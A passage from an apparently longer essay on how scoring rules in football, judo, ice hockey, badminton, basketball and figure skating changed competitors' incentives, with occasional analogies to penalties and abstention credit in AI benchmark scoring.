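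Moschini made the broadest comparison, covering 35 countries over 30 years, and found more goals and fewer draws on average. But the effects were smaller in Europe, and goals fell in Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic. He found no significant effect on either goals or draws in about a fifth of the leagues. Overall, the extra point probably reduced draws slightly in many leagues but had no dependable effect on goals.

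### Why so many matches still end level

Teams may respond weakly to the three-point rule because they dislike losing a point more than they like gaining one. *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* tested this idea on about 118,000 matches from 24 countries, covering ten seasons before and ten after each country's change. The researchers used each team's scoring record and home advantage to estimate how many draws to expect if teams played the same way whatever the score. Draws became slightly less common after the rule change, but there were still 18% more than this estimate.

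The explanation comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. Its best-known claim is that people are loss-averse, meaning they give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, by a common estimate 2.25 times as much. Under the new rule, a team that is level and already counts the point for a draw as its own can gain two points by winning and lose one by losing. With a weight of 2.25 on the loss, the break-even probability of winning is 2.25/(2 + 2.25), or about 53%. Under the old rule it was 2.25/(1 + 2.25), or about 69%. The change made attacking more appealing to such a team, but the team would still want a better-than-even chance of winning before it took the risk.

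The argument depends heavily on that weight of 2.25. Dargahi and Reilly (2024), in *Assessing an experimental rule change in the pay-offs for soccer league match*, cite two reviews of the evidence, one with a range of 1.8 to 2.1 and the other with a range of 1.1 to 1.5. With a weight of 1.3, the break-even probability under the new scale would be only 39%, and many more teams should have attacked.

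Some leagues made draws less valuable. Bulgaria gave no points for goalless draws for three seasons in the 1980s, and the American and Japanese leagues used extra time or penalty shoot-outs to settle level matches for a few seasons in the 1990s. Under these systems, draws fell to the expected number or below it. The evidence covers only a handful of seasons, but it suggests that making draws worth less can work better than making wins worth more. The corresponding change on a benchmark would be to adjust the credit for abstaining.

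The 24-country study also found that draws had begun to decline two seasons before the new points scale took effect. The third point was not yet on offer, so something else probably contributed to the decline. One possible cause is the 1992 rule that stopped goalkeepers from handling deliberate back-passes, a common way of wasting time.

### Four points for an away win

In 1981–82, the season England changed its scale, the League of Ireland tried a more elaborate one. Visiting teams earned four points for a win and two for a draw, while home teams earned three for a win and one for a draw. The league was losing spectators, many of whom preferred to watch English football on television, and its administrators wanted visiting teams to attack. They abandoned the scale after one season.

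The break-even probabilities show the flaw in the design. A defeat earns nothing under any of the scales in the table.

| Scale | Team | Win | Draw | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard | Both | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Modern standard | Both | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ireland, 1981–82 | Home | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ireland, 1981–82 | Away | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| English fifth tier, 1983–86 | Home | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
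| English fifth tier, 1983–86 | Away | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The Irish league doubled the points visiting teams earned for both a win and a draw, so they had no more reason than before to take risks for a win. The scale gave home teams more reason to take such risks, although nobody had designed it for them.

Dargahi and Reilly compared the trial season with neighbouring seasons, using 1,324 matches and adjusting for the teams, the pairing and the home team's manager. Home teams scored about 0.2 more goals a match during the trial, while away teams scored no more than usual. The share of draws hardly changed after the adjustments, but the trial season's 240 matches were too few to rule out a fall of several percentage points.

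These results fit the break-even probabilities, but the next season's do not. In 1982–83 Ireland used the modern scale, which kept a home team's break-even probability at 1/3, and the study found no significant rise in home goals compared with the old scale. Dargahi and Reilly suggest that teams also care about the points gap between themselves and their opponent. Under the trial scale, a home team that drew fell one point behind its visitor, which gave it another reason to attack. Measured by this gap, the home team's break-even probability was 3/7 during the trial and 1/2 in 1982–83. The explanation is plausible, but with a single season of each scale, the difference could also be due to chance.

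As a simple fix, they propose awarding four points for an away win, three for a home win and one for any draw. The visitors' break-even probability would then have been 1/4. No league in their study tried this.

England's fifth tier came closer to that idea in 1983, when it gave two points for a home win and three for an away win. Home teams won 46% of matches over the three seasons of the experiment, compared with 49–50% in earlier seasons, but Reade and van Ours found no statistically significant effect on results. Attendance was about 10% lower than expected, and they speculate that spectators thought the rule unfair to home teams. The true effect may be smaller, because one version of the analysis found attendance 7% lower in the fifth tier and 4–5% lower in the three divisions above, which never adopted the rule. The estimates for those higher divisions were too imprecise to rule out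 zero.

### Judo: when the first offence became free

In judo, officials changed the penalties for forbidden tactics instead of the reward for winning. A perfect throw, called an ippon, wins a fight at once, and weaker throws and holds earn lesser scores. Referees give a penalty called a shido for minor offences such as bending back an opponent's finger or taking an excessively defensive posture. Until the end of 2008, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent a koka, the smallest score. In January 2009 the International Judo Federation abolished the koka, and the first shido became a warning that gave the opponent no score. A second shido still gave the opponent the next score above a koka, and a fourth still lost the fight.

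*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) treats these offences as sabotage because they hinder an opponent's attack without adding to the offender's own score. Its data cover all 1,422 fights from the 2007 and 2009 world championships.

| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties per fighter in each fight | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Fighters with no penalty | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with two or more penalties | 10.0% | 30.3% |
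| Average time to first penalty, if any | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights decided by penalties | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Penalties more than doubled. There was no control group, but penalties had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the rise. The share of fighters who stayed within the number of penalties allowed without consequence barely changed, from 66.3% in 2007 (no penalties) to 69.7% in 2009 (none or one). Many fighters seem to have taken the extra penalty that the new rules allowed.

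The rise in second and later penalties is harder to explain, because two penalties were punished as heavily in 2009 as in 2007. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used the free offence earlier, which left them more time to commit others. Weaker fighters incurred more penalties, as did fighters facing strong opponents, but the effect of the new rule did not clearly vary with ability. Successful attacking moves fell slightly, from 1.31 to 1.21 a fight. Spectators probably did not welcome the change. The researchers asked people at a tournament in Amsterdam whether they wanted to see as many penalties as possible, and average agreement was 1.47 on a scale from 1 to 5.

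The response to the judo rule change was much larger and more consistent than the effect of football's extra point on draws or goals, probably because the judo rule changed the penalties for particular acts. Football's third point increased the reward for winning by any means, so its effects on attacking and fouling partly offset each other. An error penalty on a benchmark is closer to the judo rule because it penalises the wrong answer itself.

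Some of the increase may still have come from the referees. The study counted penalties, not offences, and a referee may be more willing to penalise a doubtful grip when the punishment is only a warning. Abolishing the koka also removed the reward for the weakest throws, so the punishment for offences was not the only incentive that changed.

The judo evidence also comes from removing a penalty, and adding one may not have an equal and opposite effect. Del Corral and colleagues cite a study by Witt, which found that when FIFA made the tackle from behind a sending-off offence in 1998, yellow cards in England increased but red cards did not. They interpret this as players replacing one kind of offence with another. If the new offences were milder, the harsher penalty may still have achieved much of what FIFA wanted.

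## Points rules that made cooperation or losing pay

A points rule can reward competitors more for a safe result, or even a bad one, than for the result the organisers wanted. In North American ice hockey, two teams level late in a game can both gain by playing safe. In a 1994 football match, a team improved its chances by scoring an own goal, and at the 2012 Olympics several badminton pairs tried to lose.

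### A point for losing in overtime

The National Hockey League (NHL), the main professional league in the United States and Canada, introduced five minutes of overtime in 1983 for games tied after the normal 60. The first team to score won and earned two points, while the loser earned none. If nobody scored, each team earned one. According to Shmanske and Lowenthal's *Overtime Incentives in the National Hockey League (NHL)* (2007), the league came to think that teams played overtime too cautiously because they feared losing the point they had already earned. About one game in seven still ended in a tie between 1995 and 1999, according to Purdue News' *Purdue prof says hockey rule changes miss the goal* (2002).

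From the 1999–2000 season, the NHL let a team that lost in overtime keep its point. It also cut each side from five skaters to four in overtime, which left more space to attack. A team that attacked and lost now earned the same as one that held on for the tie, so the chance of winning at which attacking broke even fell from 1/2 to zero.

But the change also made reaching overtime more valuable. A game won in regulation time, the first 60 minutes, still gave the two teams two points in total, while a game won in overtime now gave them three. Suppose two equal teams are level with five minutes left. Under the old scale, reaching overtime was worth an average of one point to each team. Under the new one, it was worth 1.22 points, because about 44.5% of overtimes produced a winner, who earned the extra point. An open attack in regulation still earned two points or none, so a team now needed a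 61% chance of success to break even, up from 50%. Each team had its own reason to wait for overtime, even without an agreement between them.

### More games reached overtime

Jason Abrevaya's *Fit to be Tied* (2004) tested this on 7,821 games from four seasons before the change and three after. Overtime became livelier, as the league had hoped. The share of overtimes that ended in a tie fell from 71.1% to 55.5%, and shots on goal in overtime rose by 37.5%. But the share of games that reached overtime also rose, from 19.8% to 22.2%, which is about 30 more games a season. Ties fell from 14.1% of all games to about 12.3%. Abrevaya calculated that they would have fallen to 11% if overtime had remained as rare as before, so the extra overtime games cancelled about two-fifths of the improvement.

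*Skating on Thin Ice* (Banerjee, Swinnen and Weersink, 2004) added another season. The table uses the paper's game counts, which give a slightly lower percentage for 1995–96 than the one it printed.

| Season | Games reaching overtime | Overtimes with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 18.9% | 31.8% |
| 1996–97 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| 1997–98 | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| 1998–99 | 20.1% | 27.0% |
| 1999–2000 (new rule) | 22.6% | 43.8% |
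| 2000–01 | 21.2% | 46.7% |
| 2001–02 | 21.4% | 45.2% |
| 2002–03 | 25.0% | 50.2% |

Overtime was more common in every season after the change than in any season before it, and the overall rise was statistically significant. However, neither study had a control group for play in regulation. The American Hockey League, a minor league affiliated with the NHL, provides a comparison for overtime because it adopted the two changes at different times. According to Abrevaya's figures, which Banerjee and colleagues cite, the share of its overtimes that stayed tied fell from 68% to 59% when losers began to keep a point, then to 55% when teams went down to four skaters. The points therefore seem to have mattered more than the extra space.

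### Which games changed most

Games between the NHL's two conferences offer a better test of whether teams played for overtime, because teams compete for playoff places only within their own conference. When two teams from the same conference go to overtime, one of them gives an additional point to a playoff rival, which doesn't happen when the opponent is from the other conference. *Overtime! Rules and Incentives in the National Hockey League* (Easton and Rockerbie, 2005) built this difference into a game-theoretic model, which predicted that teams would earn more points per game against opponents from the other conference.

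Later seasons fit that prediction. In 2010–11 and 2011–12, games between conferences went to overtime 23% more often than games within them, according to Sports Illustrated's *The Case for ... Three-Point Wins* (2013). Lopez (2015) found in *Inefficiencies in the National Hockey League Points System* that several teams played a significantly higher share of overtime games against the other conference. One or two of the league's roughly 30 teams might show such a difference by chance, but the overall gap is in the same direction. Once a game was in overtime, whether the teams shared a conference mattered much less. Banerjee and colleagues found that games between conferences were slightly more likely to produce an overtime winner in each of the four seasons after the change, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

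In the seasons from 2005–06 to 2011–12, the share of games reaching overtime rose from 21.7% in October to 29.3% in April, when teams are fighting for the last playoff places. An article quoted by Defending Big D's *Dallas Stars Daily Links* reports that before teams earned a point for losing in overtime, the share dropped sharply late in the season. A general trend towards closer games would not explain this reversal. Even two rivals can gain from overtime in April, because the extra point lifts both of them relative to teams that are not playing.

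Longley and Sankaran (2007), in *The Incentive Effects of Overtime Rules in Professional Hockey*, disputed Abrevaya's conclusion that all teams gain from defending late in a tied game. A strong team is a plausible exception. Under the 1999 rule, a team with a 70% chance of winning an open finish would average 1.4 points by attacking. Defending would earn it about 1.3, even if it also had a 70% chance of winning any overtime that produced a winner.

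The size of the rule's effect is uncertain because the balance between teams also affects how many games are tied after regulation. Hockey writer Paul Pidutti reports in *Overtime, loser points unleashing chaos in NHL's Season of Parity* (2025) that the share of tied games was 20.7% in 2024–25, the lowest in about two decades, and 28.1% in the first seven weeks of the next season. The count of overtime and shootout losses in his *The five trends that defined the 2025-26 NHL season* (2026) suggests that the share was heading for about 25% by April 2026. The points had not changed between the two seasons, yet this swing was larger than the whole rise after 1999. Pidutti attributes it mainly to weak teams improving while some strong ones started slowly.

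### Attempts to repair the rule

In 2005 the NHL eliminated ties. If neither team scores in overtime, a penalty shootout now decides who earns the second point. Since then, every overtime game has been worth three points in total, which gave teams a stronger reason to play for overtime. Other leagues instead changed the value of winning in regulation. According to *Bradley-Terry Modeling with Multiple Game Outcomes with Applications to College Hockey* (2021), international competitions have used a 3-2-1-0 scale since 2006, and many leagues have followed. A team earns three points for a win in regulation, two for a win in overtime or a shootout, one for a loss in overtime or a shootout, and none for a loss in regulation.

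The table compares these scales, and one proposed in *NHL scoring*, for two equal teams that are tied near the end of regulation. An NHL season-ticket holder and an English mathematician sent that proposal to the league's commissioner in December 2006. It would give the overtime winner one point and the loser none.

| Scale | Regulation win / loss | Overtime win / loss | Average from reaching overtime | Break-even probability of attacking in regulation |
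|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHL, 1983–99 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 | 50% |
| NHL, 1999–2004 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1.22 | 61% |
| NHL since 2005 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1.5 | 75% |
| International, since 2006 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Proposal of 2006 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.5 | 25% |

Teams responded to the shootout less than these figures might suggest. The break-even probability rose to 75%, but from 2005 to 2012 the share of games reaching overtime stayed between about 22% and 26% in every month except April, not far above its level before the shootout. The rule can affect only games that are close near the end, and a team that wants to keep the score level still has to stop its opponent from scoring.

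The best evidence on the 3-2-1-0 scale comes from Switzerland, whose league copied both NHL changes in 2006–07 but also gave three points for a regulation win. Franck and Theiler (2008) compared the two leagues in *One for sure or three maybe* and reported support for the theory that the overtime point sends more games to overtime unless a regulation win is worth more. Because the Swiss league made its changes together, their effects cannot be separated using its results alone. The comparison with the NHL assumes that the leagues were otherwise similar.

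Banerjee and colleagues argued that three points for a regulation win would only partly solve the problem. In their worked example, two equal teams that were better at attacking still chose to defend for the whole game. But Banerjee and colleagues seem to have overstated the penalty for losing in regulation. Once a game reaches overtime, both teams are sure of one point. Compared with that point, a regulation win on the new scale is worth two points more and a regulation loss one point less, but their formula treats the loss as two points less. With the correct value, and an overtime that always produces a winner, the incentives are the same as under the scale before 1999. By their own theorem, equal teams of this kind would then attack.

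The NHL has kept its points system. Its commissioner, Gary Bettman, has said there is little appetite for change, TribLive reported in 2025. The league has also argued that the overtime point keeps the playoff race close, a claim Grantland's *Who's Laughing Now?* calls exaggerated. If close races sell tickets, the rule may still suit the league even though it makes the last minutes of some games duller.

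### When an own goal was the best move

Organisers of the qualifying rounds for the 1994 Caribbean Cup, a regional football tournament, did not allow draws. A level match went to extra time, where the first goal, known as the "golden goal", won the match and counted as two. These Football Times' *The day scoring own goals was the only way to win* (2019) suggests the organisers wanted to reward teams for winning a close match.

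Only the winner of the group containing Barbados, Grenada and Puerto Rico would qualify. Before the last match, Grenada and Puerto Rico had three points each and Barbados had none. Grenada's goal difference was +2, because its single golden goal had counted double, and Barbados's was −1. Barbados had to beat Grenada by two goals, because a one-goal win would leave the teams level on points with Grenada ahead on goal difference.

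| Score after 90 minutes | What happened next | Who qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados ahead by two or more | Match over | Barbados |
| Barbados ahead by one | Match over | Grenada |
| Level | Extra time, with the next goal counting double | The team that scored it |
| Grenada ahead | Match over | Grenada |

For Barbados, then, a draw after 90 minutes was better than a one-goal lead. Barbados was winning 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. Barbados tried for a third goal, and when time was running out, its players put the ball into their own net to make it 2–2. If, using invented numbers, they had a 10% chance of a third goal in the time left and a 50% chance of scoring first in extra time, the own goal made them up to five times as likely to qualify.

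Grenada's players soon worked out that they could now qualify by scoring at either end, because a goal for themselves would win the match and an own goal would lose it by only one. As Kendall and Lenten describe, half the Barbados team defended Grenada's goal while the rest defended their own. Barbados held out until extra time and scored the golden goal in the 94th minute. FIFA did not punish Barbados, because its players had been trying to get the best result the rules allowed, and nobody used the rule again.

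The doubling caused the trouble, because a golden goal that counted once could have given Barbados only a one-goal win, which would not have been enough. The rule caused no such scandal in the other matches that went to extra time, since it created this opportunity only when a team needed to win by exactly two goals.

### Losing for an easier draw

At the 2012 Olympics, the women's badminton doubles began with groups of four pairs, and the top two in each group advanced to the quarter-finals. The group winner normally faced a runner-up from another group, so the format seemed to reward winning.

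Before the last match in Group A, a South Korean pair and a Chinese pair had each won both their matches and were certain to go through, so the match would decide only which of them finished first. A second Chinese pair had already finished second in Group D, which put it in the top half of the knockout draw. The winner of Group A would join it there, while the runner-up would go into the other half and could not meet it before the final. Both pairs in the match therefore had a reason to finish second. When the players in Group C realised what was happening, another South Korean pair tried to lose to an Indonesian pair for similar reasons.

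Officials disqualified all four pairs, charging the players with "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and with conduct harmful to the sport. Kendall and Lenten suggest making the quarter-final draw only after all the group matches, so that players cannot tell which position will give them an easier route. Playing a group's last matches at the same time, a common precaution, would not have helped, because the other two pairs in Groups A and C were already out.

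Football has also punished deliberate losing. Thailand and Indonesia had both already reached the semi-finals of a 1998 regional championship when they played each other, and the winner would face Vietnam, the hosts. With the score at 2–2, an Indonesian player deliberately scored an own goal. FIFA fined each team $40,000 and banned the player from international football for life. Punishment may deter an open refusal to compete, but it is much harder to prove that a player held back a little. The incentive to lose also remains until the format changes.

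### Finding the problem before the players do

The cases Kendall and Lenten collected often involve a rule meant to make sport more exciting or to ensure a match has a winner. The NHL had both aims when it introduced its overtime point. In many cases the reward also depended on something outside the match, such as the group table or the next opponent. Two teams can then benefit from cooperating at the expense of a team that isn't playing. At the 1982 World Cup, a West German win over Austria by one or two goals would send both teams through and eliminate Algeria, which had finished its matches the day before. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and neither side made much effort to score again.

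Kendall and Lenten set out to collect failures in their survey, and Kendall (2016) asked readers for more during the Rio Olympics, so the survey can't show how often rule changes fail. Calculating that rate would require a list of all rule changes, including the many that caused no trouble. Kendall and Lenten say that a rule can produce a surprise and still have the desired effect the vast majority of the time.

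They advise rule-makers to work through possible scenarios before adopting a rule, especially close matches that affect who goes through, and to ask researchers to run simulations. In effect, rule-makers should look for any situation in which a better result lowers the reward. The Caribbean rule fails this test as soon as someone writes down what each score would mean for a team that needs to win by two goals. The flaw in the badminton format appears only when the check includes the knockout rounds, because within a single match a win always counted for more than a loss.

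Simulations can also help organisers choose between less obvious options. A team has less reason to try once its final position is fixed. A study by László Csató, summarised in *Tournament design* (2024), looked at groups in which four teams play each other twice. Separating teams on equal points by goal difference, instead of by the results between them, made it less likely, usually by about five percentage points, that a team's position was fixed before the last round.

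Under the NHL's scale, a win never earns a team fewer points than a loss, so the scale would pass a test that looked at one team at a time. Its flaw appears only when both teams' points are added together, because the total depends on when the game ends. Rule-makers therefore also need to check whether teams can gain by cooperating, as football teams can by trading wins under the three-point rule.

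Benchmark organisers can run the first check on their own scoring rules. An error penalty passes this check on any single question, but organisers also need to check the final published score, which may combine several measures. On one index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, a correct answer can lower a model's score.

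## Paying for risky attempts in basketball and figure skating

Basketball and figure skating both offer more points for harder attempts and publish the points in advance, so competitors can calculate when a risk is worth taking. Professional basketball teams took decades to make full use of the three-point shot, even though it was already worth more than a shorter one. In skating, the penalty for falling on the hardest jumps was once so small that a skater who fell could outscore a rival who landed an easier jump cleanly. Officials increased the penalty in 2018.

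### When a long shot pays

Since the 1979–80 season, the National Basketball Association (NBA), the main North American league, has given three points for a shot from behind a line about 24 feet from the basket (22 feet in the corners) and two for closer shots. Players already knew the idea from a rival league, which had used a three-point line since 1967–68.

A miss earns nothing from either distance. If a player makes long shots with probability p and close ones with probability q, the long shot earns more on average when 3p > 2q, or

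**p > 2q/3.**

For a player who makes half of their close shots, the break-even probability is 33.3%. In practice it is slightly higher, because defenders foul more near the basket and those fouls can earn free throws.

The table gives league averages for three-point shots in selected seasons. The figures for 2006–07 to 2014–15 come from Star Tribune's *Bombs away*.

| Season | Attempts per team per game | Accuracy | Average points per attempt |
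|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | 2.8 | 28.0% | 0.84 |
| 1989–90 | 6.6 | 33.1% | 0.99 |
| 1993–94 | 9.9 | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| 1994–95 (line moved closer) | 15.3 | 35.9% | 1.08 |
| 1996–97 | 16.8 | 36.0% | 1.08 |
| 1997–98 (line moved back) | 12.7 | 34.6% | 1.04 |
| 2006–07 | 16.9 | 35.8% | 1.07 |
| 2010–11 | 18.0 | 35.8% | 1.07 |
| 2014–15 | 22.4 | 35.0% | 1.05 |
| 2024–25 | 37.6 | 36.0% | 1.08 |

Until the mid-2010s, players made a little under half of their two-point shots, so the average attempt was worth about 0.97 points. The average three-point attempt in 1979–80 was worth less, so teams had good reason to avoid it. They still avoided it after a season's experience. Basketball Reference's *NBA & ABA Year-by-Year Combined (Regular Season + Playoffs) Leaders and Records* lists 239 attempts for the player who took the most in 1979–80 and 169 for the leader the following season.

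By 1989–90 a three-point attempt yielded about as many points on average as a two-point attempt, and by 2006–07 it yielded about a tenth of a point more. Yet the average team in 2006–07 took fewer than half as many threes as the average team in 2024–25, at almost the same accuracy. Some teams began shooting more threes much earlier than others. The Sacramento Kings led the league in 1999–2000 with 20.2 attempts a game, according to Bleacher Report, and the average team did not pass that figure until 2013–14.

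These averages probably exaggerate how many points teams were wasting. A team deciding whether to shoot more three-pointers needs to know the value of an additional one, which may be harder than those it already takes. Between 2006–07 and 2014–15, teams added 5.5 three-point attempts a game and, by a rough calculation from the averages, made just under a third of them. Those shots were worth slightly less than one point each, about the same as an average two. Teams still gained points if the added threes replaced long two-point shots, since a two that goes in 40% of the time is worth only 0.8 points.

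After 2014–15, three-point attempts rose by another 15 a game and accuracy did not fall, so players must have become better at the shot. Teams also gave up many of their long two-point attempts. By 2024–25, players made about 54% of their twos and 36% of their threes, so the two kinds of shot were worth about the same number of points on average. Teams have kept shooting threes at a similar rate since, and CourtVision's *Three-point revolution, mid-range death, and the evolution of scoring* puts the 2025–26 figure at over 35 attempts a game.

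### Moving the line

In 1994 the NBA moved the whole three-point line to 22 feet, hoping to raise scoring. The shot was still worth three points, but it became easier. Attempts rose by more than half in one season, from 9.9 to 15.3 a game, and accuracy rose too. When the league restored the old distance in 1997, attempts fell by about a quarter.

Teams could therefore adjust quickly when the shot clearly improved. That makes habit alone a poor explanation for the slow growth in other years.

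The three seasons at the shorter distance may have had no lasting effect on how often teams attempted the shot. Attempts remained higher after 1997 than in 1993–94, but they had already been growing by about 0.8 a game each season before the line moved. At that pace they would have reached about 13 by 1997–98, and the actual figure was 12.7.

### Why teams took so long

Lack of skill explains much of why players attempted so few three-pointers in the first decade. Few had grown up practising a shot that earned nothing extra, and someone who was ten when the NBA adopted the line would not normally have reached the league until about 1990. Teams also had to find players who could make the shot. Michael Adams led the league in 1987–88 with 379 three-point attempts. By the early 2010s, according to Bleacher Report, 25 players reached that number in one season.

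Skill explains less of the later rise in three-point attempts, because accuracy in the mid-1990s was already about what it is now. Coaches may have distrusted the shot, which people first saw as a gimmick, according to CourtVision. Teams that relied on statistical analysis were more willing to use it. The Houston Rockets are one of the best-known examples. James Harden took 1,028 three-point shots for them in the 2018–19 regular season, more than four times the league-leading total of 1979–80.

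CourtVision credits Stephen Curry, the league's most celebrated long-range shooter, with starting the rise in three-point attempts. He probably sped it up, but Star Tribune's figures show attempts rising every season from 2010–11, several years before he won his first championship. League averages can't separate the effects of better shooting, better analysis and recruitment, since a team that understood the shot's value would also hire and train players to take it.

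The delay makes early evidence about a scoring change hard to interpret. An economist who saw about three attempts a game in the NBA in 1985 might reasonably have concluded that the extra point had failed. AI developers can retrain a model much faster than a league can train a generation of shooters, but they may also need time to learn how to do well under a new rule.

### How skating puts a price on a jump

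The International Skating Union (ISU), figure skating's governing body, introduced the current scoring system in 2004 after allegations of vote-trading in the pairs event at the 2002 Winter Olympics. Judges had previously given marks out of 6.0 that served mainly to rank the skaters, so no jump had a fixed value.

*Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) describes how the new system works. A technical panel identifies each jump, spin or step sequence, which determines its base value. The judges then grade how well the skater performed it. The system drops the highest and lowest grades, converts the rest into points, and adds their average, which can be negative, to the base value. Judges also mark broader qualities such as composition and skating skills, and officials deduct points for falls.

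Base values make up more than 90% of the technical score on average. Skaters therefore had a strong reason to attempt jumps with higher base values, especially quadruples, in which the skater turns four times in the air.

By 2017, some men's programmes contained so many failed quadruple jumps that the journalist Philip Hersh wanted a limit on quadruples. In *Men's figure skating has mess on its hands (and knees, and butts)* (2017), he suggested allowing one in the short programme and three in the longer free skate.

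### A fall that scored more than a clean jump

The quadruple toe loop, the easiest quadruple jump, had a base value of 10.3 points in the 2017–18 season, according to ISU's *Communication No. 2089* (2017), and the lowest grade reduced this by 4. A fall brought a separate one-point deduction. A skater who completed all four turns and fell therefore kept 5.3 points, while one who landed a clean triple toe loop with a neutral grade earned 4.3. According to Hersh's *Balancing act*, Fabio Bianchetti, who chaired the ISU committee responsible for the rules, acknowledged that a failed quadruple used to score more than a good triple.

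Skaters who fell on the harder quadruples kept even more points, because the lowest grade took off the same 4 points whatever the jump. A fallen quadruple Lutz earned 8.6 points after the deduction, slightly more than the 8.5 for a clean triple Axel, the most valuable triple.

For 2018–19 the ISU lowered the base values of quadruples and widened the range of grades from between −3 and +3 to between −5 and +5. Each step now changed a jump's value by 10% of its base value (ISU, 2018), and a fall meant a grade of −5. Any quadruple that ended in a fall therefore lost half its base value, plus the one-point deduction.

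| Jump | 2017–18 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruple toe loop, highest grade | 13.3 | 14.25 |
| Quadruple toe loop, neutral grade | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| Quadruple toe loop with a fall, after deduction | 5.3 | 3.75 |
| Triple toe loop, neutral grade | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Triple flip, neutral grade | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Triple Axel, neutral grade | 8.5 | 8.0 |

In 2018–19, a quadruple toe loop was worth more on average than a triple flip if the chance of landing it exceeded (5.3 − 3.75)/(9.5 − 3.75), or 27%, assuming a neutral grade for any clean landing. A year earlier, even a fall on the quadruple earned as much as the triple flip, so the chance of landing it did not matter.

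| Safe alternative | Break-even probability, 2017–18 | Break-even probability, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Triple toe loop | None: a fall scores more | 8% |
| Triple flip | 0% | 27% |
| Triple Axel | 64% | 74% |

A skater who landed one quadruple toe loop in five would have averaged 6.3 points per attempt under the old scale and 4.9 under the new one. The triple flip earned 5.3 in both seasons, so this skater should have switched to it in 2018.

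The calculation leaves out flawed landings that do not end in a fall, and it assumes that the skater completes the rotation. In 2017–18 an under-rotated quadruple toe loop started from 8.0 points, so a fall left only 3.0, less than a clean triple toe loop. Skaters who could not complete the turns therefore already had a reason to hold back. The old penalty was too low for skaters who could complete the turns but not land the jump.

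The best alternative also depends on the rest of the programme. The rules limit how often a skater can repeat a jump, so someone who has already done the valuable triples may have only a double Axel left for the last jump. A clean double Axel is worth 3.3 points, which is still less than a fallen quadruple toe loop earns under the new scale.

How heavily a fall counted also depended on the judges. In June 2018 Alexander Lakernik, an ISU vice-president, told Hersh that judges should take the grade the jump would have earned without the fall, perhaps +1 or +2, and subtract five. A good quadruple toe loop that ended in a fall could then get a grade of −3 and earn 5.65 points after the deduction, more than a clean triple flip. The reform would then have done little to discourage skaters with good technique. The ISU's September release listed a fall simply as −5.

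Judges did not always give falls the lowest grade, −5. A score list in the forum thread *Women and the Quad* shows 4.75 points, before the deduction, for a fallen quadruple toe loop at a junior event in Lithuania in 2018, which is half the base value. But it shows 6.44 for a fallen quadruple Lutz at a Russian domestic event that season, where a −5 from every judge would have given 5.75.

### Did skaters attempt fewer quadruples?

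Skaters and coaches expected the new scale to make skaters more cautious. The skater Vincent Zhou, who had tried six quadruples in one free skate, told Hersh that it would make people "think twice". At first, Nathan Chen's programmes seemed to confirm this. Chen had performed six quadruples in free skates in 2017 and 2018, but landed three in one competition and four in another in autumn 2019, according to NBC Sports' *Will Nathan Chen return to six quad jumps in his free skate?* (2019).

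The fall penalty may have had little to do with it. In 2018 the ISU also shortened the men's free skate by 30 seconds, cut the number of jumping passes (single jumps or combinations) from eight to seven, and let skaters repeat only one type of quadruple instead of two. Chen had landed four of the six quadruples cleanly at the 2017 world championships, a 67% success rate that is well above the break-even probability against a triple flip under either scale. At the 2022 Olympics he landed five in one programme and won gold, as Scientific American's *How the 'Quad God' lands impossible jumps* recounts.

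Rauer, Pape and colleagues (2022), in *Figure skating*, counted the jumps of the top five men at each world and European championships from 2005 to 2019. The average number of quadruple jumps per skater rose from less than one to more than three. At the world championships, the average grew by 0.03 a year up to 2011 and by 0.44 a year from 2012. They attribute the rise mainly to rules that gave skaters more reason to attempt complex jumps, though they did not test whether better training and equipment could explain it instead. Their data include only one season under the new scale and leave out falls, so the study cannot show whether the tougher penalty reduced failed attempts.

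Later counts suggest that it did not stop the growth in quadruples. The skating fan eppen has compiled the longest record, using results from national and international competitions. Their *Quads in the 2024-25 season* lists 2,022 attempts in 2022–23, 2,438 in 2023–24 and 2,982 in 2024–25, the highest total for any season. The number of skaters who tried at least one rose from 194 to 248 over those three seasons. About half of all quadruples recorded since 1983 came in the five seasons after autumn 2020.

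Growth under the tougher penalty is even clearer in women's skating. eppen found only about 26 attempts by women before the Russian skater Alexandra Trusova began competing with quadruples in 2017–18. By the end of 2024–25 the total was 1,519, most of them by Russian girls in their early teens. Many skaters took up the jumps despite the penalty, though it may have put others off.

None of these counts has a control group, so attempts might have grown even faster under the old scale. Changes in who could compete also affected the counts. In 2021–22, four Russian women made all 13 quadruple attempts by women at the six regular events of the Grand Prix, the sport's main annual series. After Russians were banned over the invasion of Ukraine, there were two attempts in each of the next two seasons, according to *Numbers show regressive impact of Russian ban in skating* (Hersh, 2023). The ISU has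 since also raised the minimum age for senior competition from 15 to 17, which excludes many of the girls who find these jumps easiest.

The new scale probably had limited influence on the best skaters because it also increased the reward for excellence. The value of a quadruple toe loop with the highest grade rose from 13.3 points to 14.25. This made the risky jump slightly more attractive to a skater who landed it nine times in ten, always with the highest grade, and whose triple flip always earned the highest grade too. The quadruple's average advantage over the triple rose from 5.1 points in 2017–18 to 5.25 in 2018–19 for such a skater.

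The Russian women seem to have been in a similar position in 2021–22, since 12 of their 13 Grand Prix attempts earned positive grades. The tougher penalty mattered most to skaters who fell often, and an error penalty on a benchmark would likewise mostly affect uncertain answers.

### The bonus for late jumps

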